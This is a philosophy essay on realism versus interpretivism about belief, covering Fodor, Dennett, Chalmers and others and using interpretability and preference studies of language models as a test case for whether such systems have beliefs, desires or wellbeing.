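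Posłajko's critics think his arguments are aimed at the wrong people. Kalis argues that everyday talk of belief serves many purposes and needs no correction, and that Posłajko's arguments are a problem for philosophers who treat beliefs as causes. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* suggests that we talk as if beliefs were separate items because, although we understand other people as wholes, often without words, we have to break that understanding up into sentences to tell someone else. Posłajko replies that the commentaries have made him reconsider how strong his position is compared with its competitors.

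Even a clear result about common sense wouldn't settle what beliefs are. A realist can still treat "belief" as Putnam treated "polio", as a word for whatever normally lies behind the visible signs, even if ordinary speakers have never thought about inner states. To test that claim, we would have to ask people what they would say if someone's insides turned out to be unlike other people's, and the studies that Curry reviews don't include this question. If people found Block's tape in an old friend's head, they might stop saying that he believed anything, or they might say that he had beliefs and a very strange brain.

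## Language models as a test case

Nobody has built Block's conversation machine, but engineers have since built machines that hold sensible conversations by other means. A language model is an artificial neural network, a set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Engineers train the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights until it is good at predicting the next word or part of a word. Further training on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

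Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe these systems as "thought experiments brought to life". Language models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text and can memorise only a limited amount of it, so they don't work as Block's machine does. They talk much as someone with beliefs does, and researchers can examine them in ways that nobody can examine a person. A researcher can record every number inside the network while the model answers a question, change some of them and run it again.

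Language models also learned to talk from text written by people with beliefs, so for a realist, what they say is weaker evidence of belief than the same words from a person. People seldom write "I think it will rain" unless they think so. A system trained to continue human writing would often produce that sentence whether or not it had any beliefs, so the sentence is little evidence that it has them. Most interpretivists ask only how well beliefs and desires make sense of everything the system would do, regardless of how it acquired those dispositions.

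The training doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs, either. Engineers train a network to predict words, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from this that predicting words is all it does. Keeping track of what a text is about may be a good way to predict how it will continue.

### Inner states that stand for things

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is quite strong and the question about dispositions is still open.

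On the first question, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from the main theories of content. Inner states should carry information, affect behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from some process like natural selection. Training is such a process because it keeps changes to the weights that improve prediction.

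One of their main examples is a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on games of Othello. The model received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or picture of the board, yet it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's inner activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the model played those games just as well, so it hadn't simply memorised which moves follow which.

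A probe can find information that the network never uses, just as a forester can read a tree's age from its rings though the tree makes no use of that information. Millière and Buckner explain that to test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter its inner state and see whether its behaviour changes. In a 2022 study, erasing the information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

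In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did something similar with a chain of reasoning. They gave one of the company's models the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found activity inside the model that seemed to stand for Texas, as an intermediate step towards this answer. When they replaced it with activity that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They warned that their methods gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

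This result is close to what Fodor asked for. The inner state seems to be about Texas, and replacing it with one about California changes the model's conclusion as the change of subject should. An interpretivist can also accept the result, and will say that the experimenters changed the model's dispositions while the replacement lasted, which is why we might say it briefly took Dallas to be in California. To get a result that the two sides would disagree about, an experimenter would have to change an inner state without changing any disposition.

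A realist also needs to know which of Fodor's boxes a symbol is in, and the experiment doesn't show this for the Texas symbol. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Suppose that the concepts of killing and of human beings are both active in a model. The model might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't, and even if we knew which, we wouldn't know whether the representation was a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

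Some researchers claim to have found an inner difference between statements a model treats as true and those it treats as false, which would be a step towards finding a belief box. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies are flawed, and Goldstein and Levinstein don't regard the matter as settled. Researchers also have to establish that a piece of inner activity stands for Texas, and they judge this partly by what the model does when the activity is present. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* states this dependence on behaviour in its title. A realist can accept it, but he can't present the inner evidence as wholly independent of behaviour.

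### New names for new things

People who doubt that language models have attitudes need another explanation of how the models produce meaningful text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already said. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this idea bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning their words have comes from the human writing they were trained on.

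The obvious objection is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer it on the bibliotechnist's behalf in stages. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it is causally connected to what the author wrote. A machine that printed single words at random from its source texts would also be copying meaningful words. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would have no more meaning than sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence.

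A machine could find the name in a sentence and swap it for another. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even though perhaps nobody has written it before. The new name and the form of the sentence come from different human sources. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale. Grammar alone wouldn't be enough, because some grammatical strings are nonsense. The models have to be sensitive to whether somebody could understand a string, and pass on that intelligibility from the texts they learned from.

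The reply works for old words in new arrangements, but a language model can also make up a name. Suppose a user asks for a short program and a name for it that nobody has used. The model calls it "Torvik", then explains how to install Torvik and what Torvik can't do. The name seems to refer to the program, and it can't have inherited that reference from a human writer, because none had used it for that program.

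The naming of Torvik would be easy to explain if the model intended to use the word for the program. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretivist can say it did. On the interpretivist's view, if the hypothesis that the model has attitudes explains the naming better than anything else we have, that is evidence that it has them. They do not claim that the model is conscious or intelligent, and they accept that on this view very simple creatures may also have attitudes.

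The argument depends on "Torvik" referring to something before the user adopts the name. A bibliotechnist could say that the user does the naming, as a couple might when they choose a child's name by opening a dictionary at random. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't have those intentions. On that view, "Torvik" only appears to refer, and the appearance needs explaining. Realists can leave this dispute open for now and ask whether the model forms an inner state when it introduces the name, and whether its later uses of the name depend on that state.

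### Are the dispositions stable?

The Torvik case is a single episode, but an interpretivist needs to know whether the model's dispositions as a whole form a pattern. This is Goldstein and Levinstein's second question.

They first consider whether a model that only produces text can do enough to have beliefs and desires, and they think it can. We can imagine a person whose whole life consisted of sending and receiving text, and there seems no reason to deny that she has beliefs and desires. Language models also play games that call for planning. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already been the player who decides whether to accept.

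Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software, provide better evidence. They break a job into parts, write programs, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail. We naturally say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the fault is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts: the user supplies the goal, most agents begin each session with no memory of the last, and their apparent goals may be a patchwork left by different stages of training. The first doubt seems weak, because employees get many of their goals from others and still want to achieve them. The third is more serious, because if it is right, no single set of desires makes sense of what the agent does.

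Slightly rewording a question can also change a model's answer considerably. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the biggest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. We could treat each conversation as a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry yesterday's agent wrote. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. But almost any answer can be explained afterwards as an attempt to please, just as Dennett's story about the lectern fits whatever the lectern does. Attributing the goal must therefore help us predict something we couldn't have predicted without it.

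Two studies from 2025 give some idea of how stable the preferences are. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and asked language models which outcome they preferred in many different pairs. One test was how often the preferences were circular, with a model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of the sets of three outcomes would be circular, because two of the eight equally likely combinations of answers form a circle. For the largest models the proportion was below 1%.

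The researchers put each question in both orders. When a model chose whichever option came first, they treated it as indifferent between the two. This reading is sensible, but also charitable in Davidson's sense, since they could equally have said that the model's preference changed with the order. An interpretivist can accept this reading, but a realist will want to know whether something inside the model tracks how good each outcome is. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could partly predict the preferences from the models' inner activity, and that this worked better in larger models. For the reasons above, though, successful prediction doesn't show that the models use what the probe finds.

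Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what language models said they liked with what they did. The models stated their preferences, then moved around a virtual environment and chose topics of conversation, sometimes with costs or rewards attached. Their choices tended to match their statements, though more closely for some models than for others. The models also answered a questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, but their answers were inconsistent when the researchers altered the prompt without changing its meaning.

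For the interpretivist, these results support ascribing preferences about topics to at least some of the models, but not a settled sense of purpose. If nothing else in a model's behaviour favours one set of answers over another, then on this view there is no fact about how much purpose it feels. A realist can reply that the questionnaire was a bad instrument. The model might have a definite inner state that its answers don't reflect, just as a thermometer can give three different readings when the patient has one temperature. But so far the realist has no particular reason to think such a state exists.

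Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that realists will find it easier than interpretivists to settle whether language models have minds. Their reason is that we have much less behavioural evidence about these models than about people, but complete access to what happens inside them. They seem right about the evidence, but realists still have to say which inner facts would amount to a belief.

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, explains why instability raises different problems for interpretivists and realists. On the interpretivist view, having a goal consists in displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, so a system must act with some coherence to have the goal at all. If its actions keep undoing one another, it lacks that goal. Realism alone does not require this coherence, because a realist may find one goal represented in a system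 now and a conflicting goal a minute later, and both representations can be real.

Shea thinks realists should add coherence to their requirements for being an agent. His example is someone at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants her friends to think well of her. She has to weigh these wants against each other fairly consistently. If she holds back from the food for her friends' sake and then gorges herself a moment later, she may achieve neither aim, however cleverly she pursues each. People often behave like this, so Shea makes coherence a matter of degree, and he expects more sophisticated agents to need better ways of achieving it.

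The requirement concerns agency, and Shea doesn't claim that an incoherent system represents nothing. A realist can therefore say that a language model has many inner states about the world and is still not much of an agent. An interpretivist who thinks that beliefs and desires have to be attributed together can't say this, because he can't work out what the model believes unless it has a fairly coherent set of desires.

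### Quasi-beliefs

Engineers often need to say things like "the model thinks it is writing for Windows", and may not want to argue about whether it really thinks. For this purpose, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that p, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretivists give the same condition as an account of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. His view, quasi-interpretivism, leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. An interpretivist will say that it always is, while a realist will say that it depends on what is inside the system.

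Chalmers doesn't think that a model's instability rules out quasi-beliefs. A person can be inconsistent about politics but consistent about where she lives, and a model likewise needs only a core of consistent behaviour for an interpreter to start attributing quasi-beliefs to it. He also argues that the quasi-believer is a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Thousands of people may be talking to the same model at once, and a single conversation may move between computers. This view resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability, and it implies that we should look for coherence within a conversation before looking for it across conversations.

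As its critics complain, the term "quasi-belief" doesn't settle much. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. ELIZA and a language model feel to him different in kind, and he thinks we eventually have to ask which systems have real beliefs and desires. Chalmers could agree, since he introduced the term so that people could postpone that question. It would be a misuse of the term to conclude that models have quasi-beliefs *instead of* beliefs.

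In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita objects both to interpretivism and to Chalmers's substitute, quasi-beliefs. He says that words like "believe" and "want" refer to states of living minds and brains, so interpretivism ascribes far too many of these states. Saying that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat, or that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play, can explain what the machine does, but in his view it doesn't describe what is going on. Quasi-beliefs avoid this mistake, but he objects that they are psychological in name only, and that someone who stopped there might miss inner states that are rich and quite unlike ours.

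DeVita gives a recent example. Researchers at Anthropic found that a language model had internal representations of emotion concepts, which influenced what it wrote. They said the model exhibited "functional emotions". He replies that nobody agrees on what an emotion is, so calling the states emotions, even functional ones, confuses more than it explains.

An interpretivist can reply that "It turns when it meets a wall" predicts nearly everything the vacuum cleaner does, so mentioning what it wants adds almost nothing. Dennett would grant it at most the very thin beliefs of a thermostat. This reply is much harder to make about a coding agent. DeVita also claims that "believe" refers to states of living brains, but that claim is what is in dispute. Functionalists and interpretivists both deny it, and so would any realist who thinks that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, might have beliefs if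 his inner states played the right role.

DeVita proposes describing models in neutral terms. In what he calls a K-state, a query selects part of a model's stored information and produces an output. A B-state adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1, and a D-state ranks the possible outputs in relation to some goal. These descriptions may help engineers avoid reading too much into a model. But a ranking in relation to a goal sounds much like a desire, and we would have to identify the goal by one of the methods that realists and interpretivists already use.

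In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give more weight to how people already talk. They hold that our everyday practice of ascribing mental states to language models gives us some reason to accept that the models have undemanding mental states such as beliefs, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They advise more caution about consciousness.

### From desires to welfare

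If a system has desires, it may also matter to the system whether it gets what it wants. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems, which they call language agents, may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Language agents combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions.

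Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and desire and find that, on most of them, such an agent has both.

| Theory | What beliefs and desires require | Does the party planner have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and to think | Yes |
| Interpretivism | Behaviour that they make sense of | Yes |
| Fodor's representationalism | Inner states with content and the right effects | Yes |
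| Lewis's functionalism | States with the roles that common sense describes | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | States with the roles that psychologists find in human beings | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism | Dispositions to have conscious experiences as well | Not fully, unless it is conscious |

They think the third row is especially clear. The agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in its files, and those sentences affect what it does, so its language of thought is English. A follower of Fodor should hesitate to accept this. An English sentence in a file gets its meaning from how English speakers use the words, and Fodor wanted an account of content that didn't depend on what anyone else meant. The follower would have to ask what gives content to the states of the network that processes the file.

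The next step is from desires to wellbeing. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that your desires are satisfied. If that is right and the agent wants the party to succeed, the party's success is good for the agent. Other philosophers list things that are good for anyone who has them, such as knowledge and achievement, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents could have some of these. Hedonists say that only pleasure and pain matter. If pleasure is a special kind of feeling, the agents probably have none. But some hedonists explain pleasure in terms of desire, and on their view an agent with slightly more elaborate representations of its own desires might have pleasure.

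We can resist the argument at the first step by adopting either of the last two theories in the table. We can also accept that the agent has desires but deny that they are the kind that count towards wellbeing. Chris Heathwood, a philosopher who defends the desire theory of wellbeing, separates being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. A man with a compulsion to switch on every radio he sees gains nothing when one comes on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might depend on how the disposition arises, so that an agent is attracted to what it pursues by reasoning from its basic goals. On that account, the party planner could be attracted to its party. But someone who thinks attraction involves finding a thing appealing will think this misses the point of the distinction.

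Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the common objection that nothing can go well or badly for a system that isn't conscious by imagining a creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. If we gave it a single unchanging experience, a plain white visual field, it seems absurd that its achievements would suddenly become good for it. The example shows that not just any experience is enough, but it leaves open whether some experience is needed, since we might require awareness of the desire or of its satisfaction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then fall back on the claim that the leading theories of desire and knowledge don't require consciousness, so the argument again depends on the table.

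Their conclusion could also apply to too many things. A novelist may work out what each of her characters would do, given what they believe and want, and on several of these theories the characters would then seem to have beliefs and desires. So Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a further condition, based on the case of a marionette. A thing has no attitudes if explaining each of its movements involves someone else's thoughts about that movement. This excludes the characters, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it also excludes companies, since when Microsoft sues Google some lawyer has to think about what Microsoft is doing. List and Pettit would reject the result about companies. An interpretivist who accepts the condition also gives up the claim that behaviour alone determines who has beliefs.

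The marionette condition may even exclude the party planner. The program that runs Smallville gives a language model a character's description and memories and has it generate the character's next action. If the language model has beliefs about the character, the character is its marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of the agent, as a brain is part of a person, and that the model alone probably lacks desires stable enough to make it an agent. But the condition concerns only thoughts, so they would still have to show either that the model has no thoughts about the character or that those thoughts are the character's own.

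## Whether the two sides are answering different questions

A realist and an interpretivist could read the same study of a language model, accept every result, and still disagree about whether the model believes anything. Since they would agree about so many of the facts, they may be answering different questions. Several philosophers have tried to divide the subject so that both sides could be right.

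### What makes someone a believer, and how a believer works

In 1969 Dennett distinguished two levels of psychological explanation. One is the personal level, which he called "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" (quoted in Hornsby 2000, *Personal and Sub-Personal*). The other is the sub-personal level, which concerns brains and nervous systems. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away. At the personal level, she did it because it hurt, and we can't usefully explain how she could tell that it hurt. At the sub-personal level, we can add a great deal about the nerves in her fingers and what happens in her spinal cord. Dennett thought that Ryle and Wittgenstein had already seen the difference. According to Hornsby, both believed that philosophers misunderstand certain questions about people when they try to answer them with facts about internal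 machinery.

On this view, in the case of the woman with the umbrella, the interpretivist explains what it is for a person to expect rain, and the realist explains how a brain gets from the sight of clouds to a movement of the arm. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, Dennett (1981) proposed splitting everyday psychology in roughly this way. Intentional system theory covers what a whole system must be like to have a given belief, regardless of its internal workings, while sub-personal cognitive psychology concerns how brains manage to be such systems. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, describes this as a reduction in two stages, from everyday concepts to intentional systems and from those to the brain.

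In Dennett's example, Jacques shoots his uncle dead in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Guardian* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed murder in Trafalgar Square, though none of them need have thought it in those words. Dennett thinks their heads need not have anything interesting in common. They are alike in that we can predict what each will do by ascribing this belief to him.

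Fodor would reply that the four men share an inner state with that content, or at least have inner states from which they would quickly derive it. He rejects the proposed division because he thinks having the right mechanism is what makes someone a believer. A psychologist who only wants to know how brains work can accept the division, but she may have no view about what belief is.

Dennett later stopped treating the personal level as independent of the sub-personal one. Hornsby defends his original position and argues that we can see attitudes causing things only at the personal level. On her view, psychologists can study the brain as they like, but this doesn't reconcile the two sides, since her view implies that Fodor was wrong to look for beliefs at the sub-personal level.

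Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, offers the realist more by distinguishing attitudes of belief, which people attribute to each other every day, from cognitive states of belief, which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He compares attitudes to colours. Physicists can measure how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects, but two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different people. About 60 per cent of people saw white and gold stripes in a photograph of a dress that spread across the internet in the 2010s, while about 30 per cent saw blue and black. Curry concludes that the colours we see are not simply ways of reflecting light, and argues that attitudes are not simply cognitive states either. People with different brain states can share an attitude, and people with the same brain state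 can have different attitudes if their surroundings differ. So someone can be sure that cognitive states of belief exist and still be an interpretivist about attitudes.

Differences between brains are a problem only for realists who identify beliefs with particular kinds of brain state, which functionalists don't do. Curry argues separately against identifying attitudes with computational or functional states. A realist can resist all of these arguments by saying that an everyday attribution is mistaken when it doesn't match the person's cognitive states. Some philosophers respond similarly to the argument about colour, saying that the dress has one true colour and that many people see it wrongly.

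### Roles and what fills them

David Lewis explained a different division in 1966 with the example of a bicycle lock. Setting the right combination unlocks it, and an unlocked lock opens when pulled gently. We can know this without knowing what is inside. If we take the lock apart, we may find a row of discs whose slots line up when the combination is set, allowing the lock to open. In locks of this design, then, being unlocked is having the slots in line. Being unlocked is a role, and the alignment of the slots fills that role. Philosophers call what fills a role its realiser. A lock of another design could have a different realiser.

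On a functionalist model, interpretivists describe the role of a belief and realists look for the state that fills it. Functionalists disagree about whether the word "belief" names the role or the state. Lewis thought it named whatever state fills the role, so that a belief might be one kind of state in human beings and another in Martians. Others say it names the property of having some state that fills the role, a property human beings and Martians could share. This looks like a difference in wording, because people who disagree about it can agree on everything that happens inside the believer.

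Realists and interpretivists also differ because an interpretivist doesn't require a separate filler for each belief. The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" has no single state that brings the queen out. We could say that the whole program fills the role, but then its belief about the queen would no longer be a separate inner cause of the kind Fodor requires. So this division reconciles the two sides only about beliefs that have their own fillers.

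### Beliefs and talk about beliefs

In 2009 Tamás Demeter separated realism about mental entities from realism about how we talk about them. As Mölder explains it, a realist about the talk thinks that "she expects rain" can be true or false, and that we say it to state a fact. A realist about the entities thinks that beliefs exist. Demeter thought realism about the entities was empty until somebody explained what a mental entity was, and János Tőzsér objected that Demeter had misdescribed it. Mölder gives it more substance by asking whether belief is a natural property, in a sense that comes from Lewis. Things that share a natural property are objectively alike, as all pieces of gold are.

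Fodor, a realist, thinks that beliefs exist and that we are trying to state facts when we talk about them. Eliminativists such as Churchland agree that we are trying to state facts, but think that we fail because nothing in people matches what we say. Others deny that we are trying to state facts. Fictionalists accept that ascriptions of belief are true or false, but think that we make them for other purposes, perhaps as people say that one triangle in an animated film is chasing another. Demeter argues in *Folk Psychology Is Not a Metarepresentational Device* that talk of beliefs only looks like a way of stating facts, and he compares it with moral and aesthetic talk.

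We may not be able to attribute a belief while leaving open whether it is real. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that people do this with robots. On his account, someone who takes a robot's mind to be real attributes different mental states to it than someone who doesn't, rather than the same states with a different attitude towards them.

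Posłajko's position, which he calls minimal non-realism, is harder to classify. He holds that beliefs exist, because sentences like "she believes that it will rain" are often true, but aren't real, because belief isn't a natural property. He argues that people who share a belief may have nothing objectively in common, and that their beliefs play no causal role. He also thinks that nobody can explain what beliefs are about in terms of more basic facts, and that our everyday concept of belief needs revising because it wrongly treats beliefs as inner causes.

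Mölder sorts these views by asking two questions: whether belief is a natural property, and how much our everyday concept claims about it.

| | The everyday concept claims a lot, such as that beliefs are inner causes | The everyday concept claims little |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief is a natural property** | Robust realism, such as Fodor's | Realism on which science finds out much more about belief than common sense says |
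| **Belief is not a natural property** | Eliminativism, and Posłajko's view of the concept we have now | Mölder's interpretivism, and Posłajko's view once we have revised the concept |

Posłajko appears twice in the bottom row, and Mölder thinks this is a problem for him. If our current concept of belief implies too much, what we currently say about people's beliefs is false, and Posłajko is a kind of eliminativist. After the revision, the concept will match the facts, which by Posłajko's own standard would make him a realist. Posłajko could reply that in practice we already use the modest concept, and go wrong only when someone asks us to explain what a belief is. Mölder thinks Posłajko hasn't shown that our use of the word differs in this way from our explanations of it.

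Fodor and Mölder are in opposite corners of the table, so they disagree about both questions, and separating the questions doesn't show that they were talking past each other. It does show that someone could agree with Fodor about one and with Mölder about the other, as Curry does. He denies that ordinary attributions of belief commit us to inner causes, but he thinks beliefs form a natural kind because of their role in social life, as money arguably does. That puts his interpretivism in the top right-hand cell, beside some realists who would reject nearly everything else he says.

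### Banning the word "belief"

William James described a dispute about whether a man walking round a tree also goes round a squirrel on its trunk. The squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Some people say he does go round the squirrel, since he passes to the north, east, south and west of it. Others say he doesn't, since he never gets behind it. Both sides agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

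To test whether two sides are answering different questions, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and checking whether they still disagree about anything. If they were arguing about what a thing is, we can introduce a new term for each side's answer. He mentions belief as a case where this might help. He says we should ask what we want beliefs to do, and which states can do each of those things, instead of asking what a belief is. In his view, "not much hangs" on which of these states is really belief.

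We can try this by defining two verbs. A person *registers* that it will rain if she has an inner state that represents that it will rain and helps to cause what she does. She *fits* the claim that it will rain if she counts as acting on that claim under the interpretation that makes best sense of everything she does and would do.

| Case | Registering | Fitting |
|---|---|---|
| The woman takes her umbrella when she sees clouds | She probably registers that it will rain | She fits the claim that it will rain |
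| A robot run by Block's lookup table takes an umbrella | It registers nothing about rain | It fits the claim that it will rain |
| A walker glimpses a rabbit and soon forgets it | She registers the rabbit for a moment | She fits the claim for that moment, if we count what she would have told a hunter |
| Two women act alike in every circumstance, but their brains record different chances of rain | They register different chances | They fit exactly the same interpretations |

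Realists and interpretivists can accept almost everything in this table. They disagreed about whether the robot believes that it will rain, but once they can't use the word "believes", neither side asserts anything about the robot that the other denies. The same goes for the two women. Both sides can agree that the woman with the umbrella would have left it at home if she hadn't fitted the claim about rain, and they can leave it to psychologists to find out what her brain registered.

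The rabbit case leaves a little more to argue about. The definition of fitting doesn't mention an interpreter, so it escapes most of Byrne's objections. But if he is right that nobody can list the relevant circumstances without mentioning beliefs, fitting lacks a clear definition, which is a problem whatever words we use.

The word "register" may also need to be divided into different senses, because Fodor and Millikan could disagree about whether Swampman registers anything. Chalmers would repeat the test on the word "represent". He says it doesn't matter whether meaning really is what Millikan says it is, and that we should ask whether the property she describes can explain what we wanted meaning to explain.

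Someone may accept the whole table and still ask which of the two is *really* belief. Chalmers replies that this is now a question about how people use a word, which linguists and psychologists can answer. He makes an exception for concepts so basic that we can't state the disagreement without the words for them. Davidson might have thought that belief was one of these, since it is hard to explain how we make sense of a person without mentioning what she believes. But we can state several disagreements without the word "belief", so the exception doesn't seem to apply here.

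The chapter *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* finds the method helpful but objects that it doesn't explain what keeps the new terms on the same topic as the old one, and that it assumes we control what our words mean. A realist might raise the second objection about belief. If "belief" refers to whatever normally causes the visible signs, as Putnam thought "polio" did, our new verbs can't change that. Chalmers can accept this and reply that it matters very little. Once doctors know which patients have the virus and which have only the symptoms, they learn nothing more about the patients by settling what "polio" means.

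### The disagreements that are left

Realists and interpretivists can still disagree about whether human brains register things in the required sense. *Entity Realism About Mental Representations* (2019) suggests asking whether mental representations exist, rather than whether the whole theory of them is true. This distinction is useful for reading the experiments on stored beliefs, which support structured records better than they support the proposed laws. The answer could also differ between a person's beliefs, since the woman may well register that it will rain but never register that the hall floor will hold her.

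The two sides can also disagree about whether saying what someone believes explains what they do or only summarises it. Calling Bergen a rainy city summarises many wet days but does not explain why it is wet today. Curry's *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* argues that beliefs do more than summarise. In his example, Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. This helps her predict that they will bet on the team, turn down an invitation to watch this Sunday's match because they expect to watch others in the summer, and be upset if Poland fails to qualify. Curry adds that people make one another easier to predict by teaching, imitating and correcting each other. On his view, beliefs are real largely because of what they do for the people who attribute them.

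Posłajko anticipated an argument like this. He says that even if the people who attribute a belief have something in common, we still need evidence that Jan and Lena share properties that support further generalisations. That seems a fair demand, and Alicja's predictions partly meet it, because she can make them before seeing either friend bet. But a realist will say that the predictions succeed because Jan and Lena have registered the same thing. If the realist is right, fitting has an explanation in the brain, and we will want to know how much fitting explains that registering doesn't.

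Chalmers would leave it to linguists and psychologists to work out which sense our ordinary word commits us to. We ascribe beliefs because of what people say and do, without looking at their brains, but Posłajko thinks that an ascription then entitles us to infer an inner state that causes behaviour. Mölder doubts that an everyday concept licenses such a specific inference. He thinks that people commit themselves only to the view that beliefs are about something and make a difference to what we do.

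A survey might not settle this, because, as Curry allows, people may say that beliefs are inner causes but not use that theory when they work out what a friend thinks. There may also be more than one way to work it out. In *The Folk Are Doing Fine*, Kalis reviews anthropological work showing that people in different cultures understand one another through many different practices.

The choice of word can have consequences when the dispute concerns responsibility. Chalmers accepts that verbal questions sometimes matter, as when a court has to decide whether a killing was murder. Courts also ask what people believed. Ben, who read that the bridge was closed and drove towards it out of habit, had registered the closure, but that morning he didn't behave like someone who believed it. If he makes his passengers late, they will blame him for failing to use information he had, so what he registered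 matters to them. But suppose a man sincerely says that women are as clever as men and gives women's essays lower marks. His students will blame him for the pattern in how he treats them, whatever sentence he has stored.

The philosopher Matthew Boyle has argued that the view of beliefs as inner states misrepresents our responsibility for them. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* quotes his complaint that it leaves us responsible only for looking after our beliefs, as he is responsible for looking after his bicycle. We seem to be more closely involved in our beliefs than that. If someone asks why you think it will rain, you give your reasons for expecting rain, not an account of how you have maintained a state. But this doesn't favour interpretivism, because fitting an interpretation isn't something we actively do either.

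Moral standing is even harder to settle. The behaviour of Block's robot could fit the claim that it wants to stay switched on, even if the robot registers no such desire. Switching it off for no reason would wrong it if fitting behaviour is enough to give a system interests, but not if the system has to register its desires. If a system also has to be conscious, we could know which desires fit the robot's behaviour and which it registers, and still not know whether it has interests. Realists and interpretivists would need a moral argument to choose between these views, and neither theory of belief provides one.

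### Why each side may refuse to settle

A realist can say that registering is more basic than fitting, since people fit an interpretation only because of what they have registered. For example, something inside the walker who noticed the rabbit must explain why she would have answered the hunter differently from the walker who missed it. On this view, the interpretivist mistakes the effects of belief for belief. That would also explain why so many people take back what they said about the robot when they learn about its tape.

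This is a strong reason to think that something inside people explains the pattern. But as Dennett argued with his frames of dots, whatever explains the pattern needn't have the same structure as the pattern. Nor does explaining the pattern make it the same thing as the pattern. A dancer's muscles and nerves explain why she dances well, but dancing well isn't a state of her muscles and nerves, and a critic can judge her dancing without knowing any anatomy.

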